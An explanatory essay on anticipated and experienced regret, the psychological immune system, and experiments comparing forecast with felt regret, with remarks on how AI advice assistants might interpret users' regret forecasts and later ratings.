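# Anticipated regret, experienced regret and the psychological immune system

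## What anticipated regret, experienced regret and the psychological immune system are

Regret is the unpleasant emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that they would now be better off if they had chosen differently. Anticipated regret is the regret a person predicts, before choosing, that they would feel if the choice turned out badly, and it can shape the decision. Experienced regret is what they feel after seeing the outcome. Psychologists who compare the two often find that people predict more regret than they later feel. This may be partly because of what *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes as a psychological immune system, a set of mostly unnoticed mental processes that make bad outcomes hurt less.

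The gap between anticipated and experienced regret is a problem for anyone who gives advice. Someone deciding about an operation or a new job usually wants to avoid regretting the choice. An adviser who relies on that person's forecast of regret may recommend something different from one who relies on what people in the same position later report. AI assistants now give advice about purchases, treatments, jobs and private life, and their developers have to decide whether it should follow the forecast, the later reports or neither.

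### Regret and disappointment

In *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007) set two conditions for regret. The person must have helped cause what happened, and it must be true, or seem true, that a different decision would have led to something better. They borrow the psychologist Janet Landman's example of the Tooth Fairy forgetting a lost tooth, which leaves the child disappointed and the parents regretful.

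Disappointment also compares what happened with what might have happened, but it holds the choice fixed and varies the world. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000), in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, make the difference precise with two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of five equally likely states of the world comes about:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
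|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $250 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Gamble B | $0 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $50 |

A person who picks A and lands in state 2 wins $100 and has reason to regret the choice, since B would have paid $250. A person who picks B and lands in state 5 wins $50 and is disappointed, because B pays more in most other states. But this person has no reason for regret, since A would also have paid $50.

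Regret and disappointment also feel different. Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people to recall an intense episode of one of these emotions and rate what they felt on a nine-point scale. People who recalled regret rated the urge to kick themselves at 7.1 on average, compared with 5.2 among those who recalled disappointment. They also felt more strongly that they should have known better, while people who recalled disappointment felt more powerless. Dissatisfied customers who regret their choice of company tend to switch to another, while those who are disappointed with the service tend to complain.

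Regret has two separable parts. Affective regret is the painful feeling, and cognitive regret is the judgement that another choice would have been better. Someone can still hold the judgement decades later, when hardly any of the pain remains. People can also regret how they made a decision, even when it turned out well. Zeelenberg and Pieters describe a guest who drives home from a party slightly drunk, arrives safely, and the next morning regrets having driven.

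### What people predict, feel and report

Anticipated regret is primarily a forecast, and it can influence a choice even if the person feels nothing at the time. The emotion researcher Nico Frijda called such forecasts "virtual emotions". Zeelenberg and Pieters count anticipated regret as a real emotion when the prospect is already painful.

Experienced regret is private, so researchers mostly study reported regret, which is what people say about their regret when asked. These reports can differ from the feeling because people may want to look as if they chose well, or may interpret the question differently than its writer intended. Still, there is some reason to trust them. Wilson and Gilbert describe a simulated dating game in which some students imagined losing and others really lost. The losers reported a better mood than those who imagined losing had predicted. Consistent with those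 reports, they also chose a smaller dose of a supposed mood-lifting herbal drug than the imaginers had thought they would want. This result concerns mood in general and doesn't show that every report of regret is candid.

In this literature, forecasters are students who predict their feelings about an event, and experiencers are students who live through it and report their feelings. Researchers often use separate groups because people who have just made a forecast may later report feelings closer to it than those they actually had.

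A low regret score also differs from retrospective endorsement, which is a person's later judgement that an earlier choice was right or that they are glad they made it. Someone who has stopped thinking about a decision may report no regret without endorsing it.

### Regret as a cost

Economists took up anticipated regret to explain why people depart from expected utility theory, the standard account in which a rational chooser weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposed that money alone describes an outcome too thinly, because people will give up some money to avoid finding out that another option would have been better. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. Its core fits in one line:

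V(x, y) = v(x) + R(v(x) − v(y))

Here x is the outcome the person gets and y is the outcome the rejected option would have given in the same state of the world. The function v gives the value of each outcome taken alone. R is zero when the two outcomes have equal value, negative when the forgone outcome is better (regret) and positive when it is worse (called rejoicing in the theory). For each option, the person works out V in each state of the world, multiplies it by that state's probability and adds the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. If R is always zero, the formula reduces to expected utility theory.

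Suppose a shopper can buy a warranty on a machine for 40 euros. Without it, there is a 5% chance of a 400-euro repair, an expected cost of 20 euros. The shopper expects to feel terrible if the machine breaks uninsured, and counts that regret as equivalent to losing another 600 euros. Five per cent of 600 is 30, so the expected loss from going without is 20 + 30 = 50 euros, and the shopper buys the warranty. If the regret would actually be equivalent to losing only 200 euros, the expected loss is 20 + 10 = 30 euros, and the shopper should keep the 40 euros. The two choices are equally good when the regret is equivalent to losing 400 euros.

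For simplicity, the sum leaves out the regret of having paid for a warranty that was never needed, which happens 95% of the time. With the larger repair regret, even a small regret of this kind, worth about 10.50 euros, would be enough to switch the choice back, since 40 + 0.95 × 10.50 is roughly 50.

Choices depend on the shape of R as well as its size. The two gambles in the table both pay $100 on average. Choosing A risks falling short of B by $150 in one state and by $100 in another, while choosing B risks a single shortfall of $250. If regret grows in proportion to the shortfall, the gambles are equally attractive, but if large shortfalls hurt more than proportionally, A is more attractive. So exaggerating only the worst regrets can still change a person's choices.

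Bell hoped that including regret in a theory of choice would make it better at advising people as well as describing their behaviour. That seems right if regret really makes people worse off, but then the number entered should be the regret the person would actually feel. A shopper who enters 600 when the true figure is 200 is guarding against three times as much regret as they would feel.

### How anticipated regret moves choices

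The Dutch postcode lottery is the best-known example from outside the laboratory. The organisers draw a winning postcode, and everyone in that area who bought a ticket wins a large cash prize. Residents who didn't buy one learn that their postcode came up and that their neighbours have won. In an ordinary lottery, people who don't play never find out whether they would have won. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004), in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, examined the postcode lottery as a case of regret aversion and argued that the unavoidable news should make it more successful than a national lottery without it. Wolfson and Briggs, in *Locked into gambling*, proposed that people who play the same numbers every week in England's National Lottery have a related motive, because they could not bear to see those numbers drawn in a game they had skipped.

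Experiments make it easier to isolate the motive to avoid regret. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, offered people a bonus for swapping one lottery ticket for another, and many refused. More people agreed when the ticket came in a sealed envelope, which removed the prospect of regretting the swap. In other experiments that Zeelenberg and Pieters review, people chose between a safe and a risky gamble. Those who knew they would learn how the safe gamble turned out, whatever they chose, leaned towards the safe one. Those who knew they would learn the result of the risky gamble leaned towards the risky one. The fear of regret therefore pushes people towards whichever option lets them avoid learning that the other would have been better, even when it is the riskier one, so it can't simply be caution.

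But regret works as an incentive only under some conditions. In *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024) asked students in Pittsburgh to price lottery tickets with an expected value of $0.61. Some students held fixed "regret" tickets and would always learn whether theirs had won, while others would not find out if they stayed out of the lottery. When students could not revise their price as the draws went on, they valued the regret tickets modestly more. When they could revise it over 30 draws, they valued the regret tickets less at first, and the difference then faded with experience. The researchers' explanation is that repeated regret lotteries let people watch and learn without entering. They found the same pattern in a second round of students, but no effect in an online sample.

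This matters for an assistant that people consult every day, because a warning about regret that works once, on a large decision, may do nothing or backfire by the tenth time they hear it.

Prompting people to think about regret can change how they feel about their choice as well. In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025), psychologists at Hainan Normal University had students inflate a virtual balloon that earned points with each pump but could burst. Students who had first thought about regret stopped at 6.05 pumps on average, compared with 7.29 for the rest, and rated their satisfaction with their choices at 4.48 out of 7, compared with 3.85. However, the prompt asked them to relive a bad decision from their past as well as to imagine regret in the game, while the comparison group recalled something routine like a bus ride. Some of the added caution may have come from the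 unpleasant memory.

How anticipated regret affects choices depends on how far ahead people look. In the consumer studies in *Remedying Hyperopia*, thinking about short-term regret led shoppers to favour necessities, while thinking about long-term regret led them to favour indulgences and spend more. If an assistant asks "will you regret this?" without saying when, it is unclear which kind of regret it means.

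### The psychological immune system

Strong feelings about an event usually fade, partly through adaptation, in which the reaction weakens as the situation becomes familiar. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of a Minnesotan who flies to Hawaii in December. A cloudy day at 70 degrees Fahrenheit is pleasant on arrival but disappointing later in the trip, once sunny days at 80 have become the standard. But they doubt that a shifting standard can explain why feelings about a single new event fade, and they give more weight to how people make sense of what has happened to them.

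In their account, an unexpected event that matters to a person draws attention and sets off a strong reaction. Surprise makes the reaction stronger. In one gambling experiment, people who lost $8 were unhappier when the chance of losing had been 20% than when it had been 80%. The person then quickly and unintentionally starts to explain the event. They find causes for it, fit it to what they already believed, and often come to feel that they could have seen it coming. Once the event looks ordinary, they think about it less, and the feeling weakens.

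Good news goes through this process too, but only a bad event that threatens a person's sense of well-being sets off the psychological immune system. The person is then motivated to find the explanation that hurts least. Wilson and Gilbert use the name for a family of defences that psychologists had studied separately, including self-deception and the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. They don't claim that these defences cure everything. The death of a loved one, a divorce or a sexual assault can affect a person's feelings for a very long time.

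Regret requires both self-blame and a better alternative, so these defences can reduce it by changing how a person sees either one. People can blame themselves less by deciding that the information was poor, that an interviewer was capricious or that anyone sensible would have done the same. Zeelenberg and Pieters conclude from several studies that people feel less regret the more justifiable their decision seems to them. They also cite research on activities that people regretted never taking up, in which older adults who thought the omission was within their control had more intense regrets than those who put it down to circumstances. People can also reinterpret the outcome, so that what happened looks better or the alternative looks worse. Both are forms of rationalisation, which here means revising one's view of an outcome, or of one's own part in it, so that it looks better, whether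 or not the revised view is true.

The process has to go unnoticed to work well. Wilson and Gilbert imagine Bob, whose partner Sarah has left him. Over time he dwells on her flaws and concludes that she was wrong for him. If he deliberately tried to stop loving her by concentrating on the rubbish she leaves in his car, he would know that he had picked the evidence to support the conclusion, and it would comfort him very little. Instead, his view of her changes without his noticing, and it seems to him that Sarah has changed.

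This also explains why people leave the process out of their forecasts. Bob has probably recovered from earlier disappointments, but he remembers them as things that didn't matter much in the end and doesn't remember making them matter less. Immune neglect is the failure to allow for these defences when predicting one's own feelings. *Immune neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) introduced the idea with six studies of setbacks such as break-ups and failed job applications.

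A second source of error is focalism, predicting one's feelings about an event while ignoring everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert report an experiment in which college football fans predicted, two months ahead, how happy a win would make them. The fans expected to be happier than usual for three days afterwards, but they were back to normal the next day. Other fans, before making their predictions, wrote down hour by hour what they would be doing on a particular Monday, which happened to follow the game. They predicted a smaller effect, which was more accurate.

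Both errors contribute to the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert call it the most common finding in research on emotional forecasts, though they note a few studies in which people underestimated the effect. Other mistakes can skew a forecast in either direction. For example, someone who pictures the wrong event can feel much worse or much better than they expected. The case for discounting a forecast of regret therefore depends on how the person arrived at it.

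### A move to another city

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to take a job in another city. She says that if the move goes badly, her regret will be 8 out of 10. She goes, the job is duller than the employer promised, and a year later she rates her regret at 3. (Had the job gone well, a 3 would not contradict her forecast, because she made it for the bad case.) Leaving aside the chance that she feels more than she reports, at least four things could have closed the gap:

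- Her forecast was wrong. She may have imagined the dull job and forgotten the evenings, the new friends and the rest of her week.
- She has new information. If her old employer has since closed her department, staying would have been worse than she thought, and she has less to regret.
- She has coped. The facts are as she feared, but she now blames the recruiter and tells herself that she would have gone stale at home.
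- Her values have changed. She used to care most about her career and now cares more about living near the sea.

There is good evidence that people can mispredict how a change of address will affect their happiness. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study of first-year students who predicted how happy they would be in various university houses, shortly before a random draw assigned them to one. On a seven-point scale, they expected an average of 3.43 in an undesirable house and 5.96 in a desirable one. A year later, the averages were 5.37 and 5.45. The students had considered location and appearance, which differed between houses, but neglected their social lives, which would be largely the same in any house. The study measured happiness, and because no student had chosen a house, it provides little evidence about self-blame.

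In practice the causes overlap. A forecast can be wrong because the person left coping out of it, and new friends can bring new values. But the causes have different implications for an adviser. If the user had simply misjudged her week, the assistant could have helped by asking her to describe it hour by hour, as the football researchers did. News of the closed department reached her only after she had left, so the assistant could hardly have based its advice on it. With coping and changed values, it is much less clear that the 3 deserves more weight than the 8, because the move itself has altered her standards or her reading of the facts by the time she gives the later score.

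The same ambiguity affects the ratings developers collect. A user who scores the assistant's advice on the day she gets it, before she knows its consequences, gives foresight feedback. If she scores it a year after the move, she gives hindsight feedback, and a high score may reflect good advice, good luck or a year of adjusting to the move.

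## Experiments that compare anticipated with experienced regret

The woman who moved to another city might have reported a 3 instead of her predicted 8 because of a poor forecast, new information, coping or a change in her values. Laboratory experiments narrow down these causes, because people's values hardly change within ten minutes and the experimenter decides what each participant learns about the options. So if people who imagine a loss predict more regret than others report after suffering the same loss, the most likely causes are poor forecasting and quick coping.

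In most of these experiments people predicted too much regret, but in one they predicted too little.

### Near misses

Most people expect to regret missing a flight by five minutes more than missing it by an hour. Psychologists shared this intuition for about twenty years before *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared it with what people actually feel. Its first study was a contest in the style of the television show The Price Is Right. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) describe the study in detail in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined* because they also ran their own version.

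The students first rated their current feelings, including regret and disappointment. They then arranged a set of household products in order of price, made a second arrangement as an alternative guess, and chose one of the two to enter for a Harvard T-shirt worth $40. Forecasters predicted how much regret they would feel if the arrangement they had rejected was correct (a near miss) or if both were wrong (a clear loss). Experiencers learned that they had lost in one of these two ways and reported their feelings three minutes later. The researchers compared the predictions and reports with the initial ratings.

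Forecasters expected a near miss to bring more regret than a clear loss. But students who actually lost by a narrow margin reported no more regret than those who lost clearly. The margin did not affect disappointment, so the forecasting error seems specific to regret.

This main result is about the difference in regret between a near miss and a clear loss, which is easy to confuse with the amount of regret after either one. Suppose forecasters predict a regret of 6 out of 10 after a near miss and 2 after a clear loss. If experiencers report 3 in both cases, the forecasters predicted twice as much regret after the near miss as people felt. If experiencers report 6 in both cases, the forecasters were right about the near miss but predicted 4 points too little regret after the clear loss. Either way, they overestimated the extra regret of a near miss by 4 points.

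Gilbert and colleagues ran the other three studies in the subway. Riders waiting for a train predicted how they would feel if they missed it by a narrow or a wide margin, and other riders reported how they felt after missing one. Those who made predictions overestimated how much more regret and self-blame a narrow miss would bring than a wide one.

The result for self-blame helps to explain the result for regret. A near miss makes the better alternative easy to imagine, and forecasters expect to blame themselves for not taking it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. That fits the psychological immune system, but the difference between forecasters and riders may also come from what each group is thinking about. A question about missing a train by a minute draws attention to the minute, while a rider who has just missed one may be thinking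 about when the next one comes. Fernandez-Duque and Landers add that the riders could earn money by answering the questionnaire, which may have made missing the train seem less of a loss.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying emotional insurance they don't need. The shopper with the 40-euro warranty may be mistaken about how bad the regret would be overall, but these studies mainly concern how much a near miss adds to it. They apply more directly to a user who says "I'd never forgive myself if I sold the house a month before prices went up". An adviser has good reason to discount the part of that fear that comes from missing the rise by only a month.

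### A failed negotiation and a good mark

Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, compared the regret people predicted with the regret they felt. In their first study, pairs of people negotiated over money. Participants who made reasonably high offers but unexpectedly failed to get a deal felt less regret than they had predicted.

The quality of the offer probably affects how much people regret a failed negotiation. According to *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making*, an Association for Psychological Science press release on the research, participants generally predicted too much regret, but those who had negotiated less greedily were also less prone to feel it. Someone who made a sensible offer can blame the failure on an unreasonable partner. This fits the evidence that people regret a decision less when they can justify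 it, and it suggests that people predicting their regret overlook how much the justification will help.

In the second study, university students who had just finished a coursework assignment predicted how they would feel if their mark was above, equal to or below what they expected. On average, the marks were better than expected. The students felt less rejoicing and slightly more regret than they had predicted, though the regret result was only marginally significant.

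Students can regret even a good mark, because they may wish they had worked harder and done better. Someone who predicts almost no regret has little room to overestimate it, so nearly any error will be an underestimate. This result is therefore weak evidence that people underestimate regret in general, but it does show that the error isn't a fixed percentage that an adviser could subtract from every forecast.

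Sevdalis and Harvey nevertheless recommend that people discount both the regret and the rejoicing they anticipate. In Bell's formula, this means shrinking both the positive and negative values of R toward zero. In the simple version of the warranty example, discounting the shopper's 600 euros of regret by more than a third would change the recommendation. Whether a discount of that size is justified depends on how large the error is and which part of regret it affects.

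### Painful feelings and critical judgements

In a study of psychology students at Central Washington University, researchers measured affective and cognitive regret separately. The students played the Monty Hall game, in which a player picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the others hide goats. The host then opens another door, always revealing a goat, and the player can keep the first choice or switch to the remaining door. Finding the car would have entered the student in a draw for a $25 restaurant gift card, but the researchers rigged the game so that everyone got a goat.

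In the first experiment, 51 students spent 90 seconds imagining and writing about losing, predicted their regret, and then played and lost. The questionnaire had five items about feelings, such as "I feel like kicking myself", and five about thoughts, such as whether another option would have gone better. Students rated each from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Predicted | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
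| Affective regret | 3.31 | 2.98 |
| Cognitive regret | 5.13 | 5.04 |
| All ten items | 4.22 | 4.01 |

The students significantly overestimated their affective regret but made no clear error about their cognitive regret. However, the difference between the two errors was not statistically significant, so this experiment alone can't establish that people forecast the two parts of regret differently.

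The errors are also small. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, students' affective regret was about 14% lower than they had predicted. Nobody has shown that the same percentage applies to money, but if it did, the shopper's 600 euros would fall to about 514, and buying the warranty would still be the better choice.

But the students had made their forecasts just before they played, and this may have pulled their later reports upwards. The researchers therefore recruited another 49 people, who played without forecasting. Their overall regret averaged 3.52, well below the 4.22 that the forecasters had predicted. This gap is more than three times as large as the gap between predicted and reported regret in the original group. An assistant that asks a user to predict her regret and later asks how much she feels may therefore make her forecast look more accurate than it was.

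The second experiment, with 76 students, used separate groups to forecast regret and to experience it. This time the difference between the two parts of regret was significant. Forecasters expected considerably more painful feeling than players reported, but their predictions of regretful thoughts again showed no significant error. Both experiments used questions about the same situation before and after the loss, which avoids one objection in the general dispute over impact bias.

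The thoughts might be easier to predict because, after a loss, "another option would have gone better" is close to a statement of fact. Forecasters who understand the game can predict that they will agree with it without knowing anything about how feelings fade.

The researchers also tried to correct the error. Before forecasting, one group wrote about the feelings they expected to have and another about the thoughts. The feelings group greatly overestimated their overall regret, while the thoughts group made no statistically detectable error. The test results suggest that the thoughts group's forecasts were still too high, by roughly a third as much as the feelings group's, but with about 25 people in each group, an error of that size could easily be chance. Writing about thoughts reduced the error but may not have eliminated it.

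An assistant could use this by asking separately whether the user would think she had chosen wrongly and how bad she would feel about it. The first answer seems to need less correction, but that doesn't make it a better guide to her welfare, because a person can think she chose wrongly without suffering much.

Two other findings make the ratings harder to interpret. In the standard game, switching wins two times out of three, but about 85% of the players stayed with their first door. The researchers did not detect more regret among those who stayed than among those who switched and lost. Most players probably didn't know the odds, so their regret couldn't reflect how well they had decided. In the first experiment, students who predicted more affective regret also had lower well-being, including lower self-esteem. The regret they later felt did not predict well-being once the researchers controlled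 for the forecasts. A very high forecast may therefore reflect the user's general well-being as well as the decision she faces.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Students who lost the original pricing contest knew they would get a consolation prize, a Harvard decal worth about $1. Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspected that this prize had helped to produce the original finding, perhaps by letting students think of the loss as a minor win. The researchers repeated the contest with 92 students and no consolation prize. Some played for $10 and received the result from a computer, while others imagined losing. The students marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line.

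After a near miss, players reported an average of 145.5 millimetres of regret, compared with 104.4 among those who imagined one. One objection is that the researchers had told the imaginers that the game was only a pilot with no money at stake, so they may not have tried very hard to imagine the loss. To check, the researchers ran a further group who took part as real contestants but forecast their feelings. Their average was lower still, at 86.7. (The paper describes regret after a clear loss as low in both groups, but the averages it prints are higher than those for a near miss, so they can't be relied on.)

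The players' behaviour supported the same conclusion. Straight after rating their regret, the students played a card game with ten cards face down. Nine were worth a dollar each and one would wipe out everything they had won. Once they had turned as many cards as they had planned, they could stop or risk one more. Among those who reached this decision, 14 of the 18 who had experienced a near miss stopped, compared with 6 of the 18 who had imagined one. Losing $10 doesn't seem to fully explain this, since only half of those with a clear loss stopped. Within the near-miss group, the people who stopped had reported more regret than those who carried on. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend only on how people use a rating scale, though the groups were small.

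There is a problem with the near-miss group, however. Of its 30 members, 12 said at the end that they doubted some part of the set-up, for example that the games were honest or that the researchers would pay out. The researchers excluded them. Only three people in the clear-loss group and four in each of the imagining groups had such doubts. The 12 sceptics had an average regret of 95, so putting them back gives

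(18 × 145.5 + 12 × 95) / 30 ≈ 125

The figure of 125 is still higher than the 104.4 that people imagined, but the gap falls from 41 millimetres to 21. Given how widely the answers varied, a gap of 21 could well be due to chance (t ≈ 1.3). This calculation is rough because no average was published for the four excluded imaginers. The gap between 125 and the forecasts made by contestants is larger, at about 39 millimetres, but that group seems to have had only nine members.

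The researchers had fixed both games, so the sceptics were right, but there are reasonable arguments both for and against excluding them. Someone who thinks the computer cheated has no reason to regret a choice, so perhaps the sceptics never experienced a near miss. But "the game was rigged" is also just the kind of excuse that a psychological immune system would produce, and forecasters would be likely to overlook it. Excluding everyone who found this excuse may have removed some of the coping that forecasters fail to predict. The researchers asked about doubts only after both games, so we can't tell whether the doubt lowered the regret or came later.

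The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't always overestimate how much regret they will feel, but much weaker evidence that they typically underestimate it after a near miss.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers attribute the difference from the earlier contest mainly to the consolation prize, and they note that the shorter delay could also have contributed. But participants in the Monty Hall experiments, which had neither a consolation prize nor a long delay, still predicted more regret than they felt.

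| Game | At stake | Consolation prize | Regret question | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing contest, Gilbert and colleagues | $40 T-shirt | $1 decal | After three minutes | Overestimated the extra regret of a near miss |
| Pricing contest, Fernandez-Duque and Landers | $10 | None | Immediately | Underestimated regret after a near miss |
| Monty Hall game | Entry in a draw for a $25 gift card | None | Straight after the game | Overestimated affective regret |

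So removing the prize and the delay can't be enough to reverse the error. The kind of choice may matter too. A player who opens the wrong door can blame luck, but a player who got all the prices right and then rejected that arrangement would find it harder to avoid self-blame. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied how easily people could blame luck while keeping everything else the same.

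Fernandez-Duque and Landers also cite earlier research in which people underestimated how much they would regret following bad advice and overestimated how much they would regret refusing good advice. Both errors make following advice more tempting. If people make the same errors with AI assistants, a message such as "you may regret ignoring this" would push users towards accepting recommendations more often than their later feelings would justify.

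### Small prizes and short delays

Spending a few minutes on another task can lower the regret people report. In one experiment in *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2009) asked students to recall a decision they regretted. Students who rated their regret immediately averaged 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for those who first listed other events from the same period and 3.59 for those who first solved some easy anagrams.

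Solving anagrams can hardly put a bad decision into perspective, as listing other events might. In a further experiment, students who rated their regret immediately averaged 4.14, while those who had filled in questionnaires about their mood, before and after recalling the decision, averaged 2.91. Both groups felt about equally responsible for the decision, so the second group doesn't seem to have explained it away. The researchers suggest that any mental task interferes with the processing people need to judge how they feel.

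This complicates the research and any attempt to copy it. A low rating three minutes after a loss may reflect coping, but it may also reflect an interruption. Similarly, the football fans may have made more moderate forecasts after writing out their plans for a day because the writing interfered with their judgement. If so, an assistant that asks a user to describe her week hour by hour might lower her forecast without giving her any insight. A company that asks about regret at the end of a long survey should expect lower scores than one that asks about it first.

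Regret can also increase with time. Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, found that people felt less regret immediately after eating something unhealthy than they had anticipated or than they felt later. The pattern was stronger in people with stronger self-control goals. A meal-planning app that asked users to rate their regret right after eating would get misleadingly low ratings, and the users' forecasts before the meal might be closer to the regret they feel by the evening.

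These experiments measure how strongly people feel soon after an outcome. Fernandez-Duque and Landers point out that the most consistent finding about emotional forecasts is that people overestimate how long their feelings will last, while there is less evidence that they overestimate the initial reaction. An experiment that ends with the session can't measure how people adapt over months, or detect regret that appears only once the consequences do, as it might with a pension plan or an operation.

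It also isn't obvious in which direction the low stakes distort the result. Losing a T-shirt is hardly enough of a threat to set off the psychological immune system, so people might cope much more actively with a lost career than with a lost contest, which would widen the gap between predicted and experienced regret. But a lost career also brings daily reminders and real consequences, which could prolong the regret. A percentage from a game show is therefore no guide to regret over a lost career. These losses were also final, so they don't show how people feel about choices they can undo.

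### The alternatives people have in mind

Regret can change when people pay attention to a different alternative, even if nothing else about the decision changes. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What You See is What You Regret*, using an online game like roulette. Players bet one cent on a number from 1 to 36. On some rounds, a banner listed a few numbers as "hot", or lucky. After each loss, players rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one.

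Regret was about 4 to 6 points higher when the winner was a hot number the player hadn't chosen than after losses with no banner. In the smaller of the two experiments, with 52 people, the range of uncertainty for this difference included zero. Each extra hot number on the list lowered regret by half a point to one point, presumably because no single alternative stood out.

In another experiment, players of a mining game sometimes had to shortlist blocks before picking one to mine. The shortlist didn't affect their chances of winning, but it raised their regret by about 7 points on average, especially their regret about the option they hadn't taken. As with the banner, larger shortlists led to less regret. These are modest effects from a game with identical options, and the experiments didn't include forecasts. But they show that regret can increase even when the person hasn't made a worse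 decision and has nothing to learn from it.

Petrova and colleagues also looked at whether regret was stronger when the chosen number was close to the winning one, either numerically or on the grid, and found no reliable effect. This fits the finding that near misses hurt less than forecasters expect, although being one number away in roulette is a different kind of near miss from missing a train by a minute.

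People can also be wrong about how good the rejected option was. *The One That Got Away* (Feiler and Müller-Trede, 2022) reports four studies, with 800, 599, 150 and 197 adults, in which people often regretted rejecting an option that was worse than they supposed. *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes the first study, in which participants used a mock dating app with nine blurred photographs. They picked two favourites and then chose one of them, which the app revealed. Half of the participants also saw the other favourite clearly. The rest, who could only imagine that face, expected it to be more attractive than it was and felt more regret.

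In the second study, people acted as recruiters choosing among ten job candidates. They made a shortlist of two, hired one, and later learned that person's true ability. They felt more regret if they didn't also learn the other finalist's true ability.

An example with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose the average test score is 50 and half of the variation in scores is luck. The best of ten candidates scores 72 and the runner-up scores 64. Good luck probably helped both of them reach the top, so the best estimates of their true abilities are halfway between their scores and the average, at 61 and 57. The recruiter hires the top candidate, discovers an ability of 61, and thinks the choice was a mistake because the runner-up scored 64. The fair comparison is with the runner-up's estimated ability of 57.

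This is consistent with the postcode lottery, even though people there fear news about the ticket they didn't buy, because the two cases differ in what people would otherwise believe. Someone who skipped the lottery would normally assume that the ticket would have lost, so news of a win makes the ticket look better. The recruiter already thinks too highly of the rejected candidate, so the truth usually makes the candidate look worse.

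Experienced regret can also be mistaken. A user who reports strong regret a year after taking a job may be comparing it with a version of her old life that was never available. Her feeling is real, but an AI system that used her rating to judge its advice would draw the wrong conclusion, just as it would if she had talked herself into being happy with a bad choice.

Better information can reduce this regret. In the third study, people who thought more highly of the rejected candidate felt more regret. In the fourth, Feiler and Müller-Trede gave some participants the best available estimate of that candidate's ability after they had decided, and those participants felt less regret than the others. In IESE Insight, Müller-Trede argues that more complete information could eliminate this kind of regret. An assistant that narrows fifty flats down to two creates the same conditions, with a large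 field, uncertain information and a memorable runner-up. When the user chooses, the assistant could tell her that the flat she turns down is probably less good than its listing suggests. It should also tell her that the same is probably true of the flat she takes.

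## Experiments on rationalisation and on choices that can be undone

Someone who has chosen one of two flats may come to like it more simply because she chose it. If most people do this, an assistant that asks for a rating a month later will get a good one for almost any flat it recommends. Psychologists have studied this kind of rationalisation since the 1950s, but the main method they used for about fifty years would have produced the expected result even if choosing had no effect on what people like.

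### Rating, choosing and rating again

The free-choice method comes from an experiment that Jack Brehm published in 1956. People rate a set of items, such as art prints or appliances, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all of them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall, which researchers call spreading. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance. On this account, the chosen item's flaws and the rejected item's good points clash with the decision, so people feel better if they come to like the chosen item more and the rejected one less.

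Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings of chosen and rejected options will spread apart even if nobody's preferences change. Their proof assumes only that people's ratings and choices both partly reflect what they like, and that the ratings contain some random error.

Suppose a student's ratings of two posters vary by chance, averaging 8 out of 10 for poster A and 6 for poster B. The first time, she rates A a point too low and B a point too high, so both get a 7. She then chooses A, because she likes it more. When she rates the posters again, she will on average give A an 8 and B a 6. The chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, a spread of 2, although she likes each exactly as much as before.

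People sometimes pick the item they like less, perhaps because they are in a hurry. If the student does this a quarter of the time, the average spread is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point. If she chooses by tossing a coin, the average spread is zero, because the bias arises only when her choice is related to what she already liked.

Comparing choosers with people who make no choice doesn't remove the bias. On average, about a quarter of the choosers in these experiments picked the item they had rated lower, and researchers often dropped them from the analysis. The researchers couldn't drop the equivalent people from the comparison group, because nobody there had made a choice. So they were comparing people who had all chosen the item they rated higher with a group that included some who would have chosen the other one.

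The same mistake can occur in experiments with no second rating. Chen and Risen discuss a 2007 experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, compared with 53% among children who had made no first choice. This difference could appear even if rejecting a sticker didn't make children like it less. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose a child prefers A to B. Her full order of preference must be ABC, ACB or CAB, and B ranks above C in only one of these. Children whose preferences never changed would therefore pick B about a third of the time.

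### Has the preference changed?

Chen and Risen also tested their argument by having students rank fifteen art prints, then rank them again a little later. After the first ranking, half the students chose between the prints they had placed seventh and ninth. The other half made this choice only after the second ranking, and didn't know in advance that they would have to. Any spreading in the second group must come from the bias, since people can't rationalise a choice they haven't made. The table shows how many places the two prints moved apart on average.

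| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, each student made twelve choices knowing that only one of the chosen prints would be a prize, and so had little to justify. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In the second, students expected to receive the print they chose. The difference grew to a full place, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

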